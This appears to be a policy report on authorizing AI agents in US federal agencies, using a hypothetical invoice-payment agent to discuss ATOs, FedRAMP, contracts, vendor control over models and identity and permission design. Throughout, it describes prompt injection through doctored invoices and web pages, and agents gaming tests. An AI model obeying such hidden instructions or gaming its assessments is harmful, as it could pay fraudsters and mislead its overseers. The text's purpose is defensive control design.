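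Some of the proposed controls would be hard to apply to an agent. One restricts a system's inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The payments office cannot accept invoices only from people it trusts, because the agent's job is to check whether an invoice should be trusted. The office could require vendors to use a form with fixed fields, which would remove the hidden line at the bottom of the printer company's invoice, but an attacker could still put instructions in the field that describes the work.

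Although the overlay is missing, an agency can still authorize an agent and must still meet the existing requirements. Under SP 800-53B, current requirements remain in force until NIST completes a new publication.

### Implement and assess: testing something that varies

Developers then put the controls in place and record how each one works. For an agent, it matters where they set a limit. They could write "never draft a payment above $5,000" in the agent's instructions, or set the financial system to reject larger drafts from the agent's account. Both would look similar in a security plan, but a doctored invoice could cause the model to violate its instructions, and the financial system would still reject the draft if the limit were set there.

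Assessors have to find out whether the controls operate as intended and produce the result the agency wants. They can test the financial system's limit by logging in with the agent's account and trying to draft a payment of $5,001. If the system is working properly, it will refuse every time. Testing whether the agent obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice can give different results from one run to the next.

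Suppose one such trick fools the agent 2% of the time. The agent would still have about a 36% chance of passing 50 tests in a row. If an agent passed all 300 of 300 independent tests, the assessor could be 95% confident that its true failure rate was below about 1%, but only for the trick tested. CAISI's attacks worked far more often once the testers wrote them for a particular model. An assessor therefore needs many repetitions, a variety of attacks and someone skilled enough to invent new ones.

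Few assessment teams may have that skill. Carroll reports that an assessment can be a phone call, a document review or a physical audit, and that its quality depends heavily on the assessor. Some assessors demand documents about physical hardware for systems that run in the cloud. Carroll argues that AI will widen the skills gap, because judging a model's training data or decisions takes different knowledge from completing a compliance file. In a hypothetical case involving a military drone program, the assessor asks for documents that nobody can produce for an AI model, and the two sides spend weeks agreeing on substitutes.

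An agency can reduce this difficulty by relying mainly on controls outside the model. An assessor with no knowledge of AI can confirm that the agent's account cannot release money. The agency then needs the error rate mostly to judge how useful the agent is and how much work it will create for reviewers. If the agent can release payments, its error rate is a direct measure of how much money the agency may lose.

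### Whether published benchmarks can help

An agency could save time by relying on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined whether existing benchmarks for agents are good enough for government. They drew their criteria from research on public administration, automation and related subjects. By these criteria, a benchmark should test connected steps of a process, use realistic tasks, cover public-sector work or work that has to meet the same requirements, and report cost and fairness.

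The researchers searched a preprint server and major machine learning conferences and found more than 1,300 papers. They used an open AI model, gpt-oss-120b, to label the papers, and refined its instructions by comparing its labels with their own on a sample of 54 papers, each labeled by two researchers.

No benchmark met all the criteria. Only eight tested a process and were specific to the public sector. They covered judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security, so none was designed for paying vendors. Of the papers, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both.

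Some labels were more reliable than others. On a scale where 100% is perfect agreement and 0% is what chance would produce, agreement between the AI model and the researchers was 100% on whether a paper reported cost but only 29.2% on whether it tested a process. The model labeled 27.3% of the sample as testing a process, while the researchers labeled 8.8%, so the true number of suitable benchmarks may be lower than eight. But the model also labeled fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than the researchers did, 15.2% against 23.5%, so it could have missed some suitable benchmarks. The main finding is more certain than the exact counts, because a suitable benchmark would have to report both cost and fairness, and almost none do.

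The most important omission for a security assessment may be robustness, which Rystrøm and colleagues left out of their criteria because papers define it in so many ways. They note that randomness in language models makes robustness important to measure, and an authorizing official needs such a measure to judge whether an agent will behave tomorrow as it did in the test. A general benchmark can still help an agency eliminate weak models, and the researchers accept that tests of ordinary office work are informative. The payments office would then have to test the remaining models on its own invoices, including doctored ones.

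### Authorize: what the official signs

According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the authorizing official receives a package containing a summary, the security and privacy plan, the assessment reports and a schedule for fixing known problems. The official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the CIO makes this decision for the agency's systems. A contractor can do the assessment, but only a government official can accept the risk.

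The official can approve the system with conditions. For the version of the invoice agent that prepares payments, the ATO could name the model and its version, limit drafts to printer maintenance payments of up to $5,000, allow access to only the four sources, and expire at the end of the fiscal year. It could also require an immediate review if employees reject more than a certain share of the drafts. If the payments office breaks these conditions, the official can rescind the ATO.

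If the authorizing official finds the risk unacceptable and nobody can reduce it quickly, the system may not operate, and it must stop if it is already running. When an authorizing official leaves, the successor must review the file and, if the risk is acceptable, sign a new or updated decision. The signature covers security and privacy risks, but does not determine whether an agent may lawfully approve a payment.

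### Monitor: when a new model needs a new decision

After approval, the agency has to keep checking that the controls work and that the risk remains acceptable. It can set an expiration date for the approval or move to ongoing authorization, in which the authorizing official regularly reviews new evidence with no fixed end date. Ongoing authorization requires a complete initial review and an agency-wide monitoring program rigorous enough to support it. For moderate- or high-impact systems, someone sufficiently independent has to produce and analyze the evidence.

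A "significant change" can trigger a new authorization decision before the next scheduled review. The framework defines it as a change likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture" of a system. Examples include a new or upgraded application and a change in how the system processes information, but they count only if they meet this definition. Each agency sets its own criteria.

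Replacing an agent's model would often meet this definition. Even if the account, tools and financial limits stay the same, the new model may be easier to trick or more likely to cheat. Smaller changes are harder to classify, because adding one sentence to the agent's instructions may change its behavior more than a routine software upgrade would. A vendor that hosts the model may also alter it without renaming it, so the payments office would have to learn of the change from the vendor or notice a difference in the results.

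The payments office would put off useful repairs if every small change required a full review, but if no change did, the ATO would soon no longer describe the agent in use. One solution is to approve the testing process as well as the agent. In 2018, an Air Force software unit called Kessel Run obtained a continuous ATO that covered its process for developing and checking software, so it could release updates without seeking a new ATO each time. The payments office could similarly test each new model or set of instructions on the same doctored invoices, and let it go live if its failure rate stayed under a limit set by the authorizing official. The official would still have to review a new tool or the power to release payments, because either would increase the damage a failure could do.

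The agency would have to keep adding new attacks to such a test, since developers could otherwise adjust the agent until it passed the old ones.

Monitoring the controls is also not enough for an agent. An agent could use its own account, stay within its limits and still draft payments for repairs that never happened, all while every control is working. The payments office would need to track results too, such as how often employees correct a draft and how often vendors complain about a missing payment.

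### The case that authorization is too slow

Carroll calls the ATO process "ineffective, slow, duplicative, and in need of reform". The brief opens with a former intelligence officer who believed civilians had died because of faulty software, while fixes for known problems waited for authorization. It focuses on the military, but FISMA and NIST's framework also apply to civilian agencies.

Little data exists on how long authorization takes. Carroll searched public and internal government sources and found no benchmarks for the total time or for any single stage. One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found that they took up to 36 months, and that more than half were delayed in getting credentials or access to an online portal. Drawing on practitioners' accounts, Carroll estimates that newcomers spend a disproportionate share of the time on the early stages, before anyone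 builds or tests the controls. Carroll presents this estimate as illustrative.

The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials for different kinds of work, and they do not all use the same procedures or forms. Officials are supposed to accept each other's assessments where they can, a practice called reciprocity. But they often cannot search each other's files, and they may prefer different controls, so teams build a new authorization package for a system that another official has already approved. Sharing works better when a program runs on a platform the government has already authorized. If the software was designed for that platform, the shared services can automatically satisfy more than 80% of the required controls.

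Carroll also blames the officials' incentives. An authorizing official may suffer if a system leaks data but not if it is delayed, so asking for one more document is the safe choice. Assessors who do not understand a technology can still check whether the paperwork looks right, which Carroll calls "compliance theater".

Defenders of the process can point out that assessing a system after a disaster is too late. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, once recommended skipping all compliance checks before authorization. Carroll rejects the idea because a financial penalty cannot repair the damage after an unassessed system has exposed sensitive data. The ATO may also be an official's only leverage over a team that wants to finish quickly and users who find security inconvenient. In the drone example, the official insists on every control at the start, fearing that the team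 will stop working on security once it has approval.

In 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Defense Department's acting CIO, called ATOs "stupid" and "archaic." NIST's framework, however, permits much of what the critics want. Agencies can tailor the controls, reuse earlier assessments and replace periodic reauthorization with continuous monitoring. This suggests that agencies cause much of the delay by how they apply the framework. But that is a weak defense of the process in practice, because Carroll finds that agencies rarely achieve continuous monitoring, even though it became a formal requirement in 2014.

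Congress has begun to discourage delays in authorization. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required department-wide deadlines for authorization decisions, written reasons for delays and a way to appeal those delays. These requirements apply to the military, so they would not directly help a civilian payments office. Carroll wants agencies to go further by publishing which controls matter most and which officials can authorize what, using machine-readable file formats, and presuming that a system approved by one military official is adequate for others.

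Carroll's most radical proposal is that once a system meets the critical controls, agencies should stop treating the rest as a checklist and use AI agents to attack the system continuously throughout its life. Continuous testing would suit the invoice agent, whose behavior varies and whose model may change several times a year. Carroll acknowledges that the automated tester may be inaccurate and that people may trust it too readily. The payments office could adopt the continuous attacks and keep the remaining controls, at least until it knew how many problems the tester missed.

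How quickly an agent should be authorized depends on what it does. If authorizing an invoice agent takes a year, some vendors may wait longer for their money, but employees can keep paying invoices themselves. That delay does much less harm than leaving a fault in a weapon unrepaired. This favors a full assessment before an agent gets the power to release payments, and a quicker one for an agent that only writes recommendations. Delays after approval can also weaken security. If a safer model becomes available in March and the authorizing official does not review it until December, the office spends nine months running a version that is easier to trick.

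## When the agent runs in a vendor's cloud

An authorizing official can inspect the invoice agent's account but probably not its model, which runs in a company's data center. Training a leading AI model costs far more than most agencies could justify, so they generally rent one. The agent's software sends the text of each invoice to the company's model, and the reply determines the next step. An agency could instead download a published model and run it on government machines. The agency would then control every update, but it would have to buy and secure the hardware, and published models are usually weaker than the best rented ones.

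### Who is responsible for what

FedRAMP, run by the General Services Administration, reviews a cloud service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the evidence. Each agency still needs its own ATO. FedRAMP tells agencies to authorize their own system, which uses the service, and never to issue an ATO for the service by itself. The authorizing official accepts the risk of that particular use. FedRAMP used to call its own approval an "authorization", and according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people believed that it accepted the risk for the whole government. FedRAMP now calls the approval a "certification".

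For an invoice agent with a rented model, the work would typically divide like this.

| Part | The vendor | The agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers | Secures and repairs them | Reads the vendor's security reports |
| Accounts | Limits what its own staff can reach | Creates the agent's account and limits it |
| Tools | Offers ways to connect the model to other systems | Decides which systems to connect |
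| Logs | Records activity on its service | Reviews the logs and records what the agent did in agency systems |
| Model | Trains, hosts and updates it | Tests it on invoices and decides whether to keep using it |

Responsibility for the model is the hardest to divide. If the model approves a false invoice, the payments office can see the error, but only the vendor can retrain the model, and the vendor may never learn of the error.

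A firm that sells invoice agents may rent its model from a third company. Since November 2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace has listed the outside resources that each service depends on and shown which of them are certified (FedRAMP, 2026). An authorizing official can use the list to find out whose model the agent runs on.

A March 2026 report from the inspectors general, cited by FedRAMP, found many cases in which agencies failed to meet their responsibilities for cloud services. Vendors, by contrast, complain that agencies repeat work FedRAMP has already done. In Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*, which a technology reseller sponsored, Representative James Walkinshaw says certified products can stall because an agency has too few people to review them. Understaffing could explain both complaints, since an office with too few people may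 be slow to approve a service and then neglect to monitor it.

### The older route and the Microsoft case

Under Rev5, FedRAMP's older route, a vendor describes its safeguards in a security plan that is often more than 800 pages long. An independent firm assesses the service, and a sponsoring agency usually reviews the package and issues the first ATO. FedRAMP describes the result as a "point-in-time assessment based primarily on a review of filed paperwork".

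*Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, a ProPublica investigation by Dudley and Burke (2026), examines the federal security review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product that handles sensitive government data. Reviewers said that for years Microsoft had failed to explain fully how it protects information moving between servers. According to an internal government report from late 2024, Microsoft had supplied too little detailed documentation for reviewers to judge the product's overall security with confidence, but FedRAMP still authorized it.

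Because documents were missing, the reviewers could not tell whether GCC High was secure. That is a serious problem for a program meant to spare other agencies from checking for themselves. Dudley and Burke also identify a potential conflict of interest, because the vendor chooses and pays the firm that assesses it. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but an assessor who wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.

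FedRAMP defends its current approach by saying that it no longer relies on such plans. Its 2026 rules replace the security plan with a record of the vendor's actual security decisions and require more evidence after certification. FedRAMP had been developing this approach for about a year when the investigation appeared. The new rules address the paperwork more directly than they address what FedRAMP should do when a product is already in wide use and its vendor cannot explain it.

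### Automated evidence under 20x

FedRAMP announced the newer route, 20x, in March 2025 and opened it beyond pilot projects in the summer of 2026. Under 20x, vendors show that they meet Key Security Indicators, which describe results. One indicator, in FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026), is that the vendor uses automation to manage the privileges of all accounts securely. Software can check much of this repeatedly, so the evidence should match the service as it runs now. A vendor can apply to FedRAMP without an agency sponsor.

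The two routes will overlap for some time. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the program will stop accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027. Existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028, although their holders must adopt many of the new rules sooner.

Both routes now use four classes.

| Class | What FedRAMP presumes it is adequate for | Longest gap between automated checks under 20x | Target for reducing the worst flaws |
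| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Pilots, tests and uses with negligible risk | 1 month (recommended) | 4 days |
| B | Most low-impact systems | 7 days | 4 days |
| C | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | 3 days | 2 days |
| D | Most systems at any impact level | Requirements still in development | 12 hours |

The last column applies to flaws that could do agencies the most harm and that attackers can reach over the internet and probably exploit. Less dangerous flaws have longer targets, up to 192 days.

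FedRAMP says the classes indicate how much security information a vendor has committed to supply, so a higher class does not mean a safer service. It also says some companies with excellent security choose Class A or B to keep government prices close to commercial ones. The payments office's system is moderate-impact, so a Class C model would be the natural choice, but a Class B model could be adequate with extra safeguards. Under FedRAMP (2026) rules for agencies, an office should not use a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the vendor is seeking a higher class.

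The targets for fixing flaws are looser than they look. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) says that vendors "must" detect and respond to flaws promptly, but only that they "should" meet the targets. The time is counted from when the vendor evaluates the flaw, and a partial repair is enough if it lowers the potential harm. The vendor also judges whether attackers are likely to exploit the flaw. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgments will count against a certification. These rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027, so little evidence yet shows how strictly FedRAMP will enforce them.

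After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman said that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies, SC Media reported.

It is unclear what would count as repairing a vulnerability in an AI agent. FedRAMP defines vulnerability detection broadly enough to include any weakness in a service, so a vendor that sells a complete invoice agent might have to treat the agent's susceptibility to hidden instructions as a vulnerability. The vendor could block one known trick within two days, but the underlying weakness would remain. If the agency builds the agent and rents only the model, the weakness also depends on the tools and permissions the agency chose.

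### What Perplexity's certification shows

In November 2026 the AI search company Perplexity became the first vendor with a Class C certification under the full 20x rules. The certification allows the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture to use its business product and its API platform, through which other software can call the service (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). OpenAI's ChatGPT and about a dozen other products already had Class C certifications from the pilot phase. Nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process.

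The certification is good evidence that Perplexity can show the government, repeatedly and in detail, how it protects its service, which matters to an agency that sends it vendors' bank details. The certification also shows that an AI company can complete the new process, which had previously certified products only at the entry level or in pilots.

Evidence that a vendor's cloud service is secure is much weaker evidence about what an agent built on the service would do. Suppose the payments office used Perplexity's API to check whether a printer company exists. The model would read web pages that anyone can write, and one of them might contain instructions to approve the invoice. The agent could follow those instructions even if every server were secure, every account well managed and every flaw repaired on time. Whether it could then pay the company would depend on the account the payments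 office had given it.

FedRAMP's special treatment of AI also began with chatbots, giving priority to services that offered "conversational AI engines" for routine use by federal workers. These services had to offer features such as role-based access control, which sets permissions by job, and keep customers' data separate. These protections are useful for agents too, but they mostly determine who can use the service and where data goes, and they do not limit what the model does with a tool.

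FedRAMP rules may make it harder for an agency to get better evidence about an agent's behavior. They forbid agencies to require additional information from a certified service unless the agency head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP, though agencies can still ask for clarification. This protects vendors from having to answer dozens of slightly different questionnaires. But if an agent can release payments, the need for prompt injection test results seems easy to demonstrate, and the payments office can run its own tests without asking anyone.

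### What the contract can add

A contract can set limits that a certification does not. OMB memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, governs how agencies buy AI. It generally applies to contracts that follow from solicitations issued since October 2025, and to renewals of older ones. Its main requirements would affect the invoice agent in four ways:

- **Data use.** The vendor may not use the agency's non-public data, or the model's outputs, to train its commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Otherwise vendors' prices and bank details could end up in a product that other customers use.
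- **Documentation.** The agency must get what it needs to meet OMB's rules on AI risk, including the extra safeguards for high-impact uses.
- **Monitoring.** The agency must be able to test the system regularly during the contract, and the vendor must give notice before adding new AI features or components. A replacement model probably counts as one.
- **Termination.** The contract must protect the agency from dependence on one vendor, for example by letting it take its data elsewhere. The agency also has to plan for when it should stop using the system.

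The notice requirement is particularly useful because a new model can invalidate the tests behind an ATO. But it is unclear whether "new AI features" covers a small update that changes the model's behavior. The payments office could avoid this ambiguity by writing its own clause, for example one that requires the vendor to announce any change to the model 30 days ahead and keep the old version available until the office finishes its tests.

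The narrower M-26-04, from December 2025, implements an executive order against "woke" AI and requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must get enough information from the vendor to judge whether a model complies, and must give employees a way to report violations, according to Government Executive's *White House instructs agencies to stop using ‘biased’ AI*. They should avoid making vendors hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Under the executive order, if a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

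M-26-04 does little directly for the payments office, because a neutral model can still pay a false invoice. Its requirements may help indirectly, since a description of how the developer trained and tested a model can also be relevant to security. A sensible contract would go further and require the vendor to report attacks, supply logs in a usable format, and cut off the agent's access within a stated time of the agency's request.

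These contract terms give the agency a remedy when a vendor breaks a promise, but they cannot reverse a payment or reveal a change that nobody noticed.

### The vendor's control over its model

The vendor controls how the next version of the model is trained, however the contract divides the work. The Pentagon treated this control as a security risk in its dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic let national security agencies use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. Three days later, the department's CIO ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

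Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the department's reasons. An official cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to change the model's weights and safeguards. The official also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation, which raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

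On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2-1. It applied a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so the law does not require a bad motive.

Anthropic had told the court that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". This reasoning applies well beyond the military. The payments office could insist on keeping the model it tested in January, but by December that model might lack a year of improvements against prompt injection. If the office instead accepts each new version, it also gets any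 other changes the vendor has made.

The government's case is strongest where an interruption could lead to deaths. If a commander relies on a model during an operation, a vendor's power to make it refuse a task is dangerous even if the vendor means well. After an earlier ruling in April, MeriTalk quoted acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

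In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the law more narrowly. She argued that the law covers deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Henderson warned that the next vendor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The majority's technical point is hard to dispute, but it is true of every company that hosts and retrains a model, so it cannot by itself explain why Claude is a greater risk than a competitor's product. The difference was Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term. The department could reasonably see that refusal as a sign of future interference, but it could also have bought another model without labeling the company a security risk. At the hearing, two judges raised a separate concern about unpredictability, and one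 called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern also applies to every vendor, whatever restrictions it sets.

On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached the opposite result in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The judge found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under that narrower law. But it disagreed that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and found that the company was excluded because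 it had refused the contract term.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably grant it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

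The dispute also affected civilian agencies. In February, President Trump ordered all of them to stop using Anthropic's products, though a court order had suspended the ban by April. The 2018 law also lets the heads of civilian agencies exclude a supplier. A payments office could therefore lose its model because of a dispute unrelated to invoices. It can prepare by testing a second vendor's model on the same invoices and keeping enough trained employees to process payments by hand. It should also set the payment limit in its own financial system, so that the limit stays in place if the vendor changes.

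## How an agent is identified and its permissions limited

A payment limit in the agency's financial system works only if the system can identify which requests come from the invoice agent. Enforcing the limit takes three steps. Identification gives the agent a name, authentication tests whether the program using that name is the agent, and authorization determines what the agent may do. Agencies have long done this for employees and conventional software, but it is harder for an agent because an agent acts on someone else's behalf and chooses its own next step.

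### One request from start to finish

Suppose the agency has chosen the version of the agent that prepares payments, and a clerk asks the agent to process the printer company's $4,200 invoice. The steps below roughly follow an invoice-processing example in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project with contributors from companies such as Google, IBM and Amazon.

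1. The agency's platform starts the agent. A separate service inspects the running program and issues it an identity document that soon expires. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for such documents.
2. The clerk logs in. OpenID Connect, a standard for sharing the result of a login, lets other systems confirm who the clerk is.
3. The agent obtains a token, a signed piece of data that works like a visitor's pass. The token names both the clerk and the agent acting for the clerk, lists the permitted actions and has an expiry time. The agency can issue it under OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access without giving it a password.
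4. The agent asks the financial system to create a draft payment of $4,200, and presents the token.
5. A policy check compares the agent, the clerk, the action, the data and conditions such as the amount with the agency's rules.
6. The financial system creates the draft, refuses, or holds the request for an employee. It records the result either way.

The system would accept the $4,200 draft but reject one for $5,001. It would also reject an attempt by the agent to release the first draft, because the agent has no right to release anything. If the agent asked to pay an account other than the one in the vendor register, the system could hold the request until an employee had phoned the vendor.

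Under zero trust, no request succeeds merely because it comes from inside the agency's network or because the previous one succeeded. In January 2022, OMB gave agencies until the end of fiscal year 2024 to meet a set of zero trust goals, so agencies should already have many of the parts they need. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends building on these and warns against a separate identity system for agents.

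The first step can show that the approved program is running, but not that it is behaving sensibly. The coalition also wants high-risk agents to prove which model they are using, by matching it against a signed list. The payments office could do that with a model on its own machines, but for a hosted model it would have to trust the vendor to say which model is running.

The policy check depends on the quality of its rules. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample rule for an invoice agent allows a payment if the agent has the right role, the user is an accounts payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. The printer company's doctored invoice might pass. The company is an approved supplier and $4,200 is under the limit, so only the risk score could stop the money from going to the thief's account. The rule also checks each payment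 separately and doesn't limit the total.

Both gaps are easy to close without relying on the model to recognize a trick. The financial system can take the bank account from the vendor register, ignoring any account the agent supplies, and it can cap the agent's daily total.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The example assumes that the agent has an identity of its own. Two other arrangements are quicker to set up.

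| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Who acted, according to the log | What stopping the agent involves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It borrows an employee's login | Everything the clerk can reach | The clerk | Blocking the clerk as well |
| It uses a shared service account | Everything that any program on the account needs | The account | Blocking every program on the account |
| It has its own identity and delegated authority | Only what the agency allows the agent and the clerk has delegated | The agent, on behalf of the clerk | Blocking the agent or withdrawing the delegation |

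Federal employees generally log in with a smart card and a PIN, so a borrowed login would probably mean an agent working on the clerk's computer after the clerk has logged in. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post about weak identity practices, acknowledges that this arrangement is convenient and that many developers prefer it. But the agent can impersonate the clerk and use all of the clerk's access. If a false payment goes through, the log shows the clerk's name, and the clerk can plausibly say that the agent did it. The arrangement lacks non-repudiation, the security term for ensuring that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it.

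A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Agencies have used such accounts for years, and one that serves a single scripted bot can have narrow permissions and be easy to trace. When several agents share an account, each gets more access than it needs. If an invoice agent needs five access rights, a travel agent six and a contracts agent seven, with no overlap, their shared account needs 18. An attacker who hijacks the invoice agent then gains 13 rights that the agent doesn't need. In one of the coalition's hypothetical failures, an attacker manipulates an invoice agent into altering supplier records and starting fraudulent payments, and the log records only a shared technical account.

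The third arrangement gives the agent its own account and makes it carry a person's authority as well. In set notation, where ∩ means "only what appears in both":

Permitted actions = agent's rights ∩ rights the clerk delegated ∩ actions the agency's conditions allow

The agent cannot edit vendors' addresses, even for a clerk who can, because the agent's own account lacks that permission. An intern who is not allowed to create drafts also cannot get one by asking the agent.

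NIST also recommends this arrangement for organizations, and describes agents as "first-class entities" that need their own identifiers and credentials. Its post says it has become common for people to hand their own credentials to agents, but it gives no figures, and the coalition's scenarios are invented. The case for separate identities therefore depends more on long experience with shared passwords than on measurements of agents. The advantage for tracing actions, however, follows from what the log contains.

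Delegation is less straightforward when an agent starts work without a request. The payments office, for example, may want the agent to start on invoices that arrive at night before the clerk comes in. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes an agent's own rights from those it uses on someone's behalf. Under that distinction, the agent could use its own rights to read the mailbox overnight, and wait for a clerk's delegation before drafting payments. If the head of the office wants drafts ready by morning, a written delegation for the fiscal year could authorize the system to issue a new short-lived token for each invoice, so that a stolen token would soon stop working.

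### The security controls that apply

Four controls in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, cover most of the requirements for identifying an agent and limiting its permissions. The second column gives the lowest of the three security baselines that includes each control. The invoice agent's system is moderate-impact.

| Control | Lowest baseline | What the agency must do | What it means for the invoice agent |
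| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account management (AC-2) | Low | Approve, monitor, review and remove accounts | A named manager reviews the agent's account and closes it when the work ends |
| Separation of duties (AC-5) | Moderate | Identify duties that need different people, and set access to match | The account that drafts a payment cannot release it |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Moderate | Allow only the access that assigned tasks need | The account can read four sources and create small drafts |
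| Service identification and authentication (IA-9) | None | Make chosen services and applications prove their identity before they communicate | The agent connects to the financial system under its own name |

The control on least privilege already covers agents, because it applies to users "or processes acting on behalf of users". The control on separation of duties is harder to apply, because it concerns the duties of individuals and an agent is not an individual. An agency can still apply it by treating the agent's draft as the work of the clerk who delegated the task and requiring another employee to approve it. The financial system can enforce this only if the token identifies the clerk, because a shared service account would not show which employee to bar from approving the draft.

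No baseline includes service authentication, so a team that adopts the moderate baseline unchanged could leave it out, even though an agent constantly connects to other systems. The authorizing official can require it when approving the security plan. The account management control doesn't forbid shared accounts, but it requires the agency to have a way of changing their credentials when someone leaves the group. An agency could therefore comply with the baseline while using an arrangement that NIST's own post advises against.

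### Forty rights or five

A clerk gains permissions over the years by covering for colleagues and joining projects, and nobody removes the old ones. The invented numbers below illustrate how much of that access the invoice agent wouldn't need.

| System | Clerk's rights | Agent's rights | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail | 7 | 1 | Read the invoice mailbox |
| Contract database | 6 | 1 | Read printer maintenance contracts |
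| Financial system | 12 | 2 | Read records of completed work, and create drafts up to $5,000 |
| Vendor register | 3 | 1 | Read vendors' entries |
| Travel, leave, shared files and others | 12 | 0 | Nothing |
| **Total** | **40** | **5** | |

An agent using the clerk's login would have 35 rights it does not need. Combinations of rights also matter, because an agent can connect systems in ways that nobody planned. In another of the coalition's scenarios, a customer-support agent combines records from several tools and emails them outside the company, though each tool might look harmless on its own. The difference between the clerk and the agent is even larger for combinations than for single rights. A set of *n* rights contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the clerk's 40 rights form 780 pairs and the agent's five form only 10, which a reviewer could examine in an afternoon. One of those 10 pairs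 lets the agent read both bank details and mail, which is safe as long as it cannot send mail.

Counting an agent's rights is a crude measure of risk, because one right can matter more than all the others. If an agent with five rights received a sixth, to release payments, the count would rise by only one, but the agent could then send money to a thief without anyone else being involved.

Preparing a payment and releasing it have to be separate rights in the financial system. Many systems bundle them into one role, such as "payments clerk", so an agent given that role gets both. Telling the agent not to release payments is no substitute for removing its right to do so. The right to change a vendor's bank details should also be separate, because an account that can edit the details and draft the payment can make a false payment look correct to the employee who approves it.

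Separation of duties works because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or join the same fraud. If two employees each miss 10% of false invoices and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. If an agency instead uses one agent to prepare payments and another to release them, and both run on the same model and can be deceived in the same ways, both could miss nearly 10%. A review of permissions alone would not reveal this weakness, because the agents have separate accounts. Using a different model for the second agent would help somewhat, but one attack can work on several developers' models. A fixed rule in the financial system, or a person who looks at the original invoice, is a more independent check.

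### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy named the confused-deputy problem in 1988, using a story about a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into software. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to save some output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing data. The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using.

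Delegated tokens largely solve this version of the problem. The token identifies both the agent and the clerk to the financial system, which rejects the request if either lacks permission. The Coalition for Secure AI insists on repeating the check at every connection and at the final system, because if only the first connection were checked, a later program could act on its own wider authority.

The doctored invoice is a harder case because the vendor who hides an instruction in it never logs in. The token still names the clerk and the agent, and both are allowed to create drafts, so the policy check cannot detect that the vendor prompted the request. Narrow rights limit the damage, but identity standards do not give the financial system a way to trace the instruction to its source.

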